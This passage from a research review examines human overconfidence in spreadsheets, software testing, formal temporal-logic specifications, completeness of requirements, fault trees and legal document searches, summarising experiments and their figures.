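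Authors learn to skip checking much as drivers learn to take risks. Fuller pointed out that speeding rarely causes an accident and always gets the driver there sooner. An author who skips checking also finishes sooner and avoids tedious work, while any harm comes later, if at all.

The usual evidence for this explanation is the contrast between well-calibrated bridge players and poorly calibrated blackjack dealers. A bridge player bids to win a certain number of tricks and learns within minutes whether the bid succeeded. Wagenaar and Keren (1985), in *Calibration of probability assessments by professional blackjack dealers*, studied the dealers alongside statistical experts and lay people. Shanteau, who compared many professions, concluded that experts are well calibrated only if they get consistent and detailed feedback on their errors.

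Lack of feedback does not fully explain overconfidence, because many people who constantly learn their results are still overconfident. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players, who had an average of 18.8 years of experience and a public rating based on their results. On average, they claimed to be 89 points better than their rating, which is like expecting to outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly two to one. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed, which suggests that most were not simply improving faster than their ratings showed. Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while top-rated players were well calibrated.

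*Unskilled and optimistic* found that even bridge players who got feedback after every session made overconfident predictions, although they knew fairly accurately how their skill compared with other people's. Their calibration may depend on what they are judging, since a player can blame a bad session or a low rating on luck but can't easily dispute the result of a single bid. Shanteau and Phelps found that experts also often blame their wrong judgements on something other than themselves. Feedback therefore seems to be necessary for good calibration but not sufficient.

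Knowing more about a subject does not necessarily make people less overconfident about it. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, to answer 20 questions about the technology industry and 20 about the university. For each question, participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure, such as the number of undergraduates. Each group knew more about its own subject, and its ranges there were centred closer to the true figures. But those ranges were also narrower, so they missed the true figure about as often as the other group's did. In a second experiment, both experts and novices wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident.

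### Testing what ought to work

Programmers do test their work, but mostly with tests that are likely to pass. Klayman and Ha called this habit the positive test strategy. People test an idea on cases where they expect it to hold, not on the cases most likely to prove it wrong. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) distinguishes this strategy from confirmation bias, which concerns beliefs people already hold, though writers on software often use the two terms interchangeably.

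Suppose a program should accept any discount from 0% to 50%. A programmer following a positive test strategy tries 10% and 25%, and both work. If the programmer forgot to make the program reject larger discounts, only a test that tries one, such as 60%, will reveal the mistake.

In two experiments, *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) found that people with different amounts of expertise tended to test only what the specification described the software as doing. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) found the same bias in every condition, though expertise and more complete specifications seemed to reduce it. Testers' comments as they thought aloud showed that they took their ideas about what to test from the specification. *Positive test bias in software testing among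 professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005), a review of this work, reports about four tests designed to show that the program works for every one that challenges it. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and tested in the same one-sided way.

Programmers neglect negative tests, which try to make the program fail, although these are more useful than positive ones. Causevic, Shukla and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD*, collected the tests that employees of the Indian software company Infosys wrote during a programming experiment. Only 29% were negative, but these revealed 71% of the defects that the tests found, so a negative test found about six times as many defects on average as a positive one. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, combined an experiment on test design with three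 replications and found that confirmation bias was substantial and that time pressure made it worse. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* reports preliminary evidence of the same bias in tests designed by ChatGPT-4.0, now an old model.

The habit extends beyond testing. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of the research, describes professionals who overestimated how completely they had searched old documentation. They tended to search only the parts they already knew.

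These experiments are good evidence about which tests people choose, but they don't show how much the choice adds to confidence. To find out, researchers could require some programmers to write half of their tests to break the program. If those programmers were still as overconfident as those who chose their own tests, one-sided testing would not be an important cause of overconfidence. It is probably not the main cause for spreadsheet authors anyway, since Takaki saw her participants do hardly any testing.

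### Many small risks

In the second experiment, Panko also asked the students how likely they were to make an error in a single cell. The average answer was 12.5%. If each cell has a chance *e* of being wrong, and errors in different cells are independent, all *N* cells are right with probability (1 − *e*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

At an error rate of 12.5% per cell, the chance of at least one error is 99.6% for the 42 cells of the income statement and 96.5% for the 25 cells of the wall. After finishing, the unwarned students put these chances at 30% and 31%. The calculated chances come from the formula 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per cell and n is the number of cells. Panko's paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets, but his results follow from the formula with a minus.

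The students' 12.5% estimate for one cell is high, although Panko calls it "shockingly low". Students who worked alone on the easier income statement made errors in 4.6% of their cells. The students overestimated the chance of an error in a cell but greatly underestimated the chance of an error somewhere in the sheet. A 30% chance of an error in 42 cells implies a chance of under 1% per cell, far below their 12.5%.

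The two estimates could both be true if errors come in clusters. If one misreading spoils ten cells at once, the chance that the sheet contains an error is lower than the formula gives. But a rate of 12.5% means an average of about five wrong cells per sheet, so if only 30% of sheets have any, the faulty ones must average about 17 wrong cells out of 42. The 27 faulty sheets in Panko's 1996 wall experiment had 30 errors between them, so such clustering is unrealistic. Some students may also have misunderstood the question and given the chance that exactly one cell would be wrong.

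Two further results suggest that the students did not relate the chance of an error in one cell to the chance of an error in the whole sheet. The warning considerably raised their estimates for the sheet but barely changed their estimates for a cell. The unwarned students' final estimates were practically the same for the two tasks, although one had 17 more cells. At an error rate of 1% per cell, a sheet with 69 formulas has an even chance of containing an error, and one with 300 has a chance of about 95%. An author who judges a large sheet by how easy each formula was will therefore be badly overconfident. Showing authors this arithmetic would test the explanation. If they understood it and still put the chance of an error at 30%, something else would have to be causing their overconfidence.

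### A neat appearance

Reithel, Nichols and Robinson (1996) showed people four spreadsheets, which were either short or long and either poorly or well formatted. According to Panko's summary, people had only modest confidence in three of them and much more in the long, well-formatted one. Length alone should have lowered their confidence, because a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error.

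In 2003 Panko suggested that overconfidence reflects a kind of denial, in which people stop thinking about whether a spreadsheet is right when it is too long to check easily and its formatting suggests that its author took care. Later he suggested that people quickly answer an easier question, such as whether the spreadsheet looks professional, instead of whether it is right.

Good formatting did not have the same effect on the short sheet, so neatness alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people trust a sheet more. Perhaps a tidy sheet suggests a lot of careful work only if it is long. Trusting neat sheets more would be reasonable if careful authors both format well and make fewer errors, but that would not explain why people trusted the long sheet more than the short one.

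The experiment also studied readers, not authors. Authors know how much care they put into a sheet, so they don't have to guess it from the formatting. To test whether appearance influences authors too, researchers could have some students format their finished sheets before estimating the chance of an error, and have others estimate it straight away. If the two groups gave the same estimates, appearance would matter only when people judge other people's work.

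### Not noticing errors

Panko later argued, in his 2014 paper on overconfidence, that people are largely blind to their errors as they make them. He compares this with drivers' blindness to risk. Howarth found that fewer than 10% of drivers approaching children who wanted to cross the road took any action, and those who did acted too late to help if the children had stepped out. Svenson found that drivers who did not know a road slowed down for its blind bends, but drivers who knew it did not.

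Panko gives two reasons from psychology. First, the brain keeps us unaware of many of our errors because attending to all of them would use up its limited capacity. This lets us act efficiently but gives us poor intuitions about how often we go wrong. Second, fast, effortless thinking, which Kahneman called System 1, can produce a wrong answer with no hint that it might be wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. If it cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

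Forgetting the second crew member is the same kind of mistake, which would explain why people with faulty sheets in the wall experiment were about as confident as people with correct ones.

Authors may gain confidence by catching some errors while staying blind to others, if they catch and remember their typing slips but never notice their omissions. The evidence from drivers and the bat-and-ball problem doesn't show that this happens with spreadsheets. Researchers could ask authors how sure they are of each cell right after they fill it in. If authors were less sure of the cells that turned out to be wrong, the problem would be that they disregard their doubts by the time they judge the whole sheet, not that they are blind to their errors.

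### Could noise produce the gap?

Some overconfidence can arise without the biased judgement that all these explanations assume. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu pointed out that people have only a rough idea of how well they have done, and that random errors in their estimates push the average estimate away from the extremes. If almost everyone fails, estimates have much more room to be too high than too low.

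Moore and Healy put the argument in terms of what people expect beforehand. After a task, people have an impression of how they did. They know that the impression is unreliable, so they compromise between it and their earlier expectation. If impressions are right on average, the average estimate is

*w* × earlier expectation + (1 − *w*) × true result,

where *w* is between 0 and 1 and gets larger as impressions get less reliable. When a task is harder than expected, the estimates come out too high, even though nobody is biased.

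Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students, who each took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions. Before seeing a quiz, the students expected to get 5.36 right on average. On the hard quizzes, they averaged 0.71 right and afterwards estimated that they had got 1.50. Their estimate had therefore moved 83% of the way from 5.36 to 0.71, so *w* is about 17%.

Panko's students who worked alone estimated an 18% chance of an error, but their actual error rate was 86%, a gap of 68 points. The nearest available figure for what they expected beforehand is 40%, which unwarned students in the second experiment gave for the harder income statement before building it. If the students who worked alone had started from 40% and their impressions had been as good as the quiz players', their average estimate would have been 78%, leaving a gap of eight points. Even if they had started by thinking an error impossible,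 their estimate would have been 71% and the gap 15 points. Impressions as noisy as the quiz players' could therefore explain between about an eighth and a fifth of the 68 points.

Authors' impressions may be much less reliable than quiz players', because people usually know when they can't answer a quiz question. But unreliability alone doesn't explain an average estimate as low as 18%. If the students' answers had been pure noise, spread evenly between 0% and 100%, they would have averaged 50%, which accounts for 36 of the 68 points. If the students had learned nothing from building the sheet and simply repeated an expectation of 40%, that would account for 46, but it would leave open why they expected so few errors to begin with. Noise would also have made some students too pessimistic, but all 35 gave estimates below 86%.

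The direction in which estimates moved is the strongest evidence against noise as the main cause. Under Moore and Healy's formula, experience should bring people closer to the truth. But the unwarned students' estimates for the income statement fell from 40% before building to 30% afterwards, while the true rate was 85%. Their estimates for the wall also moved away from the truth, as did the warned students' estimates for the income statement. The warned students' estimates for the wall started seven points too high and ended 12 points too low. Building a spreadsheet seems to give people an impression of success that is wrong on average, which the formula rules out.

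A related objection is that researchers choose tasks that are harder than they look. Moore and Healy note that overconfidence falls when researchers pick questions at random from a familiar subject. Panko did choose the income statement, but he made the task easier than an earlier version by removing a capital purchase that most students could not handle. Errors are also common in companies' own spreadsheets, where no researcher chose the task.

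### What authors expect of other people

In both of Panko's experiments, students were far too optimistic about other people as well as themselves, which suggests that self-flattery is not the main reason authors feel sure.

| Who was judging | Own chance of an error | Others' chance of an error | Sheets with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, students alone | 18% | 22% | 86% |
| First experiment, groups of three | 13% | 21% | 27% |
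| Second experiment, not warned | 31% | 23% | 69% |
| Second experiment, warned | 43% | 40% | 57% |

The figures for others refer to people working in the same way, alone or in groups. Students who worked alone put the error rate of groups at 10%, and groups put that of people working alone at 33%, still 53 points too low. This suggests that most of the gap comes from underestimating how often anyone gets such a spreadsheet wrong. Authors who don't combine small risks, or who seldom hear about errors that are discovered, would make this mistake about everyone. Failure to notice their own errors explains it only if authors judge others by themselves. They may well do so, since in Moore and Healy's quizzes people's own scores influenced what they expected of others.

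Moore and Healy's theory predicts how the first two columns differ. People know less about others than about themselves, so their estimates for others stay closer to what they expected beforehand. On a hard task, they should therefore overestimate themselves, overestimate others even more and conclude that they did worse than others. This happened in the quizzes. On the hard ones, students believed they had done worse than a randomly chosen earlier participant, and they underestimated their relative score by 1.36 questions. On the easy ones, they overestimated it by 0.48 questions.

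Judging by the results, the income statement was a hard task, so under the theory students should have expected others to do better than themselves. In the second experiment they did, with error estimates of 23% for others and 31% for themselves, a result Panko called a surprise. In the first experiment, students working alone expected others to do slightly worse. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the difference was four points and the median estimate was 10% for both themselves and others.

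The difference in the second experiment has the right sign, but the experiment is a problem for the theory in another way. The theory predicts that people's estimates for others will fall between their estimates for themselves and their earlier expectation. For the unwarned students, that means between 31% and 37%, but their estimate for others was 23%. The theory also predicts that students who found the task easier than expected will think others found it a little harder than they did. That happened in the first experiment if students began by expecting an error rate above 22%, but Panko did not ask them beforehand. The theory can fit the first experiment if "hard" means how the task felt, and the sign of the second if it means how the task turned out, but neither meaning fits both.

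The warning changed students' views of others more than their views of themselves. After building, the warned students' average estimates were higher than the unwarned students' by 17 points for others and 12 points for themselves. On the wall, the differences were 15 points for others and three for themselves. Students who had read that 40% of their predecessors got the wall wrong accepted that other people would often fail, but the figure hardly affected what they thought of their own finished bids.

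## How sure people are when they read and write formal specifications

Engineers who verify software or plan the movements of robots often write their specifications in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when. Linear temporal logic, a long-established version, adds a few operators to ordinary logic: "always", "eventually", "after" (meaning in the next state) and "until". For a robot that has to reach a flag on a field with opponents in red, an engineer might write:

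always (not *red*) and eventually *flag*

A run of the robot is the sequence of states it passes through. A run satisfies the formula if the robot never touches red and reaches the flag at least once.

Whether this formula is right depends on what the engineer wants. In capture the flag, a team wins by bringing the flag back to its own side, so a robot that reaches the flag and stays there satisfies the formula without winning. Anyone who approves the formula because they think it guarantees a win has overlooked this case.

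### Readers who judge whether a specification is good enough

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, measured how well people make this judgement and how sure they are of it. They used signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time windows, so a formula can require, for example, a speed of at least 3.31 from time 473 to time 490. They recruited 62 adults from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods. The researchers had lowered some participants' self-rated familiarity after reading their explanations, because a few had mistaken everyday arithmetic for formal logic.

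Participants learned the notation and the rules of a simple game of capture the flag, and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. A case showed the starting positions and a specification that the blue team's plans had to satisfy. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, meaning that every plan satisfying it would win; that no plan could satisfy it; or that it allowed plans that lose. The formula above allows plans that lose. After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". They earned 67 cents for each right answer, and the best scorer received a $25 bonus.

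On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have averaged 10, but half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 15.

Participants were usually right about the valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan that fitted the specification and stopped when they found it. One such plan shows that the specification can be satisfied, but checking that it guarantees a win requires looking for a plan that fits and loses. Programmers make a similar mistake when they test only the cases that should work.

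Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to have been the main problem. Some cases showed the specification as a raw formula, others as indented English text and others as a decision tree. Participants tended to like the English version best, but the format made no significant difference to their scores. The length of the specification and how deeply its parts were nested made no significant difference either, although all the specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

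### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, with a difference of 0.09 standard deviations (d = 0.09). If confidence follows a bell curve in both cases, one participant's average confidence on right answers would be higher than another's on wrong answers about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005) because the test compared each person with themselves and could detect a small but consistent shift. A difference this small would still be nearly useless for deciding which approved specifications to have checked again. The coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested had similarly poor resolution when they judged patches.

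The 13 people familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Their high confidence is the more informative finding, because the group was too small for the lack of a significant difference to mean much. The other 49 people were slightly more confident when they were right (d = 0.12, p = 0.002). If the 13 had shown an equally consistent difference, the same test would typically have given a p-value of about 0.12, so they may have had the same faint sense of when they were wrong.

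They also had some reason to be more confident, since people with more familiarity tended to score higher. But the correlation was only 0.28, and scores varied widely among people who knew the field.

Siu and colleagues concluded that participants tended to be overconfident, particularly those familiar with formal methods. This seems right, because people who are wrong more often than not have no good reason to be confident in a typical answer. The size of their overconfidence is unknown, however, because a five-point rating can't be subtracted from a percentage. The same problem arises with Brown and Gould's spreadsheet developers.

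Researchers in the field may share this misjudgement. Siu and colleagues searched for papers published from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors. The claim has some basis, since every number in a formula stands for something definite, which is seldom true of the numbers inside a neural network. But readers can still fail to work out a formula's exact meaning.

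The experiment was difficult for its participants in some ways, because they were new to the game and experts in formal methods rarely check specifications by hand. Software could have answered every question, because winning at capture the flag has an exact definition. When the only definition of success is what somebody wants, software can't do this, and a person's unaided judgement matters more.

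Ordinary training may not be enough to improve that judgement. Siu and other researchers later tried using active learning, a standard teaching method, to help people validate specifications, and reported the work in *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024).

### What trained people infer from a specification

In the 1990s, Rick Vinter, Martin Loomes and Diana Kornbrot tested people trained in a specification language called Z. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* describes their four main experiments, which involved 120 academic staff, students and software professionals with an average of 4.6 years' experience of Z. Participants read a short specification and chose which of four conclusions followed from it, with no time limit.

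One specification, for a nuclear reactor, stated that if the cooler is above its maximum temperature, the status report will not be "OK". Participants learned that the report was not "OK" and had to choose what they could conclude about the cooler. The right answer was "nothing", because the report could fail to be "OK" for other reasons. In the hardest version of this type of problem, 45% of participants drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

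The experiment on "if" statements had 40 participants. Those who read about realistic systems such as the reactor got 90% right, and those who read the same logic in terms of shapes and colours got 79%. But in the other experiments, the group with abstract wording did better on many tasks.

Small changes of form made a large difference. Vinter and colleagues used their results to build a statistical model of how likely a given reader was to make a mistake. In one of their examples, the rule is that if a missile is not at its target, the report is "miss". If the report is "hit", the missile must therefore be at the target. The model gives an expert a 4% chance of getting this wrong, and a novice who reads the same logic in single letters about a 40% chance. If the author rewrites the missile rule so that a report of "hit" implies that the missile is at the target, the chance of error falls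 to 0.5% for an expert and 2.9% for a novice. Both versions lead to the same conclusion here, so if a reader is equally sure of both, that confidence can match the reader's accuracy on at most one of them.

The paper gives no ratings of confidence in individual answers, so it is unknown whether readers were equally sure. The closest measure is participants' ratings of their own expertise, which correlated with their accuracy on the "if" problems at 0.45. Years of experience correlated about as strongly (0.41). Self-assessment was therefore more informative here than in Panko's wall experiment, possibly because the 120 participants ranged from novices to people who had used Z for many years, and people who differ that much are easier to rank.

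In an earlier pilot study, the participants were experienced software engineers who knew the experiment was about reasoning errors. On one task, they all made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of specification into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that a project team could easily miss mistakes that everybody makes, even with peer review. Agreement among reviewers would then raise everyone's confidence without improving the specification.

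People carry some, but not all, of their everyday reasoning errors into formal specifications. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1997), in *Quantified reasoning in formal specification*, found that many of the usual errors with "all" and "some" also occurred in Z. In *A study of disjunctive and conjunctive reasoning in formal logic*, however, trained computer scientists made only some of their everyday errors with "and" and "or". The formal notation helped them reason, but they still made mistakes.

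### What writers get wrong

People make mistakes more often when they write a specification, turning an intention into a formula, than when they read one. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied both reading and writing in linear temporal logic. Two of them had attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew something about the subject, noticed.

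They first had 90 students in a logic course write questions and answer each other's. They then gave the questions that had revealed the most misunderstandings to two later classes and to 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. Most of the questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light, but one class, which explained its reasoning aloud, had questions about a locomotive instead.

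| Participants | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

These rates probably overstate how often people go wrong in ordinary work, because the researchers had selected questions that caused trouble and the participants had no software to show them what their formulas did. In the class of 57, 18 of the answers counted as wrong were correct under a reasonable reading of the question that the researchers hadn't intended. If those count as right, the error rate for writing falls from 47% to about 41%.

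The most common mistake in writing was to leave out an "always". One question asked for a formula meaning that whenever the red light is on, the blue light will be on then or later. The answer is

always (*red* implies eventually *blue*)

Without "always", the formula checks the red light only at the first moment, so if the light is off then, the panel can do anything afterwards. Authors may well miss this if they try the formula on a panel that starts with the red light on, because the formula will accept a run in which blue follows and reject one in which blue never comes on.

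In each of the three groups, at least half of the faults the researchers classified were either a misplaced "always" (usually one left out) or another missing constraint. Most of these formulas were too permissive, like the specifications that Siu's participants wrongly approved. Omissions were about as common in the wall experiment.

Researchers made subtler mistakes. Asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first, some wrote

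eventually (*red* and after (always (not *red*)))

This formula requires only that some red state is the last one, so a light that goes on, off, on again and then off for good satisfies it. However, the formula seems to describe a light that comes on only once and then stays off. Four of the researchers' answers had a mistake of this sort, as did the answers of 15 students. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper and had heard it in talks.

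Other authors had the right parts but connected them wrongly. In the capture-the-flag formula, for example, an author who realises that the robot must also come home might add "and eventually *home*". If the robot starts at home, it has already met that condition before it moves, so it can still stop at the flag. The author has to put the return inside the first condition, as "eventually (*flag* and eventually *home*)", so that home comes after the flag.

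Software may accept a faulty formula without an error message. Some students wrote "after" between two events, as in English, although in their version of the logic it applied to a single condition. Their software treated the space between two terms as "and", so the formula was legal but meant something else. The software was based on the modelling tool Alloy, whose maintainers agreed to change this rule after hearing of the result. Without such a change, someone who makes this mistake has no more reason to doubt the formula than a programmer has to doubt insecure code that runs.

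Testing the system against the formula may not reveal the mistake either. Greenman and colleagues note that the check passes if both are wrong in the same way.

Greenman and colleagues asked the class of 57 how confident they were in their answers, but their paper reports only the errors. To be well calibrated, the students would have needed an average confidence of 53% that each formula they wrote was correct, and the researchers 72%. Confidence in a whole specification should be far lower, because the chance of at least one error grows with each formula, an effect that spreadsheet authors underestimate in their own work. If a specification needed ten formulas and each independently had the researchers' 28% chance of being wrong, all ten would be right less than 4% of the time.

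### Judging one's own formula

Nearly all of the evidence on confidence comes from people reading specifications they didn't write. The evidence on writers is mostly about errors. Authors might judge their own formulas better than Siu's participants judged other people's, since they know what they meant and have thought about each part. They might also do worse, because an author who believes that "eventually" refers to the first time the red light is on will still believe it when rereading, and the formula will look right.

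Some informal evidence suggests that authors find it hard to see what their own formulas mean. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how researchers wrote formulas for dangerous driving situations from an international standard. They used a program that works out what a formula means and generates examples, and they revised their drafts until the formulas meant what they intended. They remark that users often discover a gap between what a formula means and what they intended, and that the program was useful even to people with a background in logic, such as themselves. They don't report how many drafts were wrong or how sure they had been of them, so the paper can't show overconfidence, but it does suggest that authors learn something from examples that they don't get from rereading.

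Greenman's materials would make it fairly easy to test directly whether authors or other readers are more overconfident about a formula. Researchers could ask people to write a formula and state the probability that it is right, then ask another person the same question about that formula. A computer can check whether a short formula is equivalent to the correct one, as it did for the students' answers, so there would be no dispute about what counts as an error. The test would also show whether either group is less confident in the faulty formulas.

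People who approve a specification drafted by a language model know what they want, as an author does, but they have to work out the meaning of a formula they did not write, as a reader does. Their task closely resembles the one that Siu and colleagues set. Knowing what they want might help them do better than Siu's participants did, but it could also lead them to see a condition in the draft that isn't there, such as that the robot must return with the flag.

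## Judging whether anything is missing

It is harder to judge whether a specification is complete than whether it is correct, even when it is short and in plain English. Readers can compare a mistaken requirement with what they want, but to notice a missing one, they have to think of it themselves.

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot writes an objective with three requirements:

1. At six every evening, the kitchen floor is free of crumbs and dust.
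2. The robot never touches a person or a pet.
3. The robot returns to its charger before its battery runs out.

A robot could sweep all the crumbs and dust into the hall every afternoon, steer around the cat and go back to its charger. It would meet all three requirements, but the owner would not accept it. As with the rule for the wedding guests, rereading the list can't reveal the problem, because none of the lines is about the hall. The owner has to think of where else the dirt could go. If they add a line about the hall, the robot might empty the dust into the sink instead, so the list would still be incomplete even though all four lines were correct.

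The owner can check whether the second requirement is correct by asking if the robot should ever touch a person or a pet, and might remember that the cat won't move without a gentle nudge. The requirement's wording suggests what to think about. To check whether the three requirements are complete, the owner has to find an unacceptable behaviour that satisfies all of them, and their wording gives little hint of where to look.

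Allwood's and Panko's participants also failed to notice many of their omissions, but solving a statistics problem or preparing a bid produces a number, and the author may check the work again if that number looks odd. Someone writing a list of requirements has no such result to check until someone builds a system to satisfy them.

### Lists with causes removed

Researchers can test how well people judge completeness by removing items from a list. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe one such experiment, which they had published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree (a diagram of the ways something can go wrong) for a car that won't start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed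 because a car wouldn't start were due to each branch.

Ninety-three students got the full diagram, and two smaller groups got versions with three of the six branches missing. Everyone was told in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

Students with the full diagram put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students whose diagram lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. The table shows these answers as the share of failures that people thought the named branches covered.

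| Who saw a shortened diagram | Branches removed | Share they thought it covered | Share it covered, judging by the full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 86% | 53% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 77% | 39% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 79% | 56% |

The experiment had no count of real failures, so the last column uses the estimates of people who saw the full diagram. The gaps of 23 to 38 points show that the groups disagreed, but don't directly show how wrong anyone was. The gaps may even understate the error, since the full diagram could also lack causes nobody thought of.

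The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing branches' share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students with the same branches missing. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. By these figures the mechanics did a little better than that, though only 29 took part. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were likewise less biased but still did not adjust fully.

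Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found two reasons for this effect. People gave too little weight to faults that didn't readily come to mind, and it was unclear which branch some faults belonged to. A student who counts a faulty starter motor as a battery problem has not forgotten about starter motors, so part of the gap comes from students interpreting the named branches too broadly. The instructions also called the branches "major", so a student could reasonably infer that anything missing was minor. Russo and Kolzow tested this by varying how credible the story behind the diagram was, and found that credibility did not explain the effect.

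In a specification, it is a mistake to stretch a rule to cover cases it doesn't mention. The robot's owner may feel that the line about the kitchen floor also covers the hall, because sweeping dirt next door is obviously not cleaning. A person doing the job would probably understand it that way, but software that checks the rule as written would check only the kitchen floor.

### Searching until satisfied

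*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied two lawyers who had to judge whether they had found enough of the relevant documents. They were defending a company in a large lawsuit and had a database of nearly 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. IBM's search software could find every document containing a given word or combination of words. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two legal assistants who knew the case ran the searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for more searching as often as they liked. They had stipulated that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory.

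To find what the lawyers had missed, Blair and Maron then drew random samples from the parts of the database that seemed likely to hold more relevant documents. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that they came from outside their own search results. For the 40 requests measured this way, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents on average, with a range of 2.8% to 78.7%. Only one request passed 75%. These figures are upper limits, because there may have been more relevant documents outside the sampled parts.

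If the lawyers' satisfaction meant that they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, they were too confident by at least 55 percentage points on average. Blair and Maron interpreted it that way, although a lawyer might also have settled for less after several rounds of searching. The results astonished the lawyers, so they had probably believed they were finding most of the relevant documents.

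The searchers missed so much because other people had used words they didn't think of. The lawsuit concerned an accident, and they searched for "accident" along with relevant names. Some documents instead mentioned an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and people who may have been to blame tended to choose the milder words. The minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the searchers had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. In over 40 hours of searching, Blair and Maron found five different names for one device, and they stopped only because they ran out of time.

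The lawyers had little chance of noticing any of this from their results. On average, 79% of the documents they received were relevant, and they could not see which relevant documents were missing. Blair and Maron checked whether the lawyers had taken the high share of relevant documents as a sign that the set was complete. When a lawyer was satisfied with the first set of results, 85% of the documents in it were relevant, but the difference from the overall 79% was not statistically significant. This is at best a hint that correct results make people feel they have complete ones.

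Salton (1986) discussed the study alongside ways of broadening a search, such as cutting off word endings and adding synonyms, which might well have found more documents. The software in the study already accepted lists of synonyms, but users had to supply them, and someone who didn't think of "difficulty" as a word for an accident would not have listed it.

Other people have also overrated their searches, as the lawyers did. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1986) point out in *Calibrating databases* that finding information in a database involves a series of choices about where to look. MacGregor, Fischhoff and Blackshaw (1987) concluded that people overstated how successful their searches of electronic databases had been.

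### Making the list longer

An author who worries that a requirement is missing will probably try to think of more. This should make the list of requirements more complete, but it may also make the author more confident than the additions justify. Jørgensen, of the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, reports four experiments on a similar question in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism of and Over-Confidence*. In each, he randomly divided software professionals into two groups and had one group put more effort into listing what could go wrong with a project. In the first three, developers then estimated how many hours they would need to build a system and how likely they were to succeed. In the fourth, project managers judged whether next year's edition of a conference they were attending would be a success.

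| Participants | Average number of risks listed (less effort / more effort) | Median estimate of hours | Median chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers in Ukraine | 2.5 / 3.0 | 160 / 150 | 80% / 80% |
| 49 developers in Vietnam | 1.0 / 3.4 | 120 / 80 | 80% / 85% |
| 50 developers in Poland | 1.0 / 4.1 | 316 / 200 | 70% / 80% |
| 29 project managers in Norway | 2.9 / 7.9 | not asked | 55% / 70% |

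People who listed more risks were at least as confident in every experiment as those who listed fewer, and they thought the work would take less time. Most of the differences could be due to chance. Only the difference in the Polish developers' confidence was significant at the usual 5% level, and only barely, on a one-sided test. However, combining the four tests of confidence by a standard method gives a probability of about 2% for results this consistent if the longer lists had no effect.

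Jørgensen could check the estimates in the Polish experiment because four companies had already built nearly the same system, taking a median of about 700 hours. Both groups' estimates were far too low, and the group with the longer lists underestimated by more. The developers in that group thought they had only a 20% chance of overrunning their estimates by more than 25%, but three of the four companies had overrun their own by much more than 25%.

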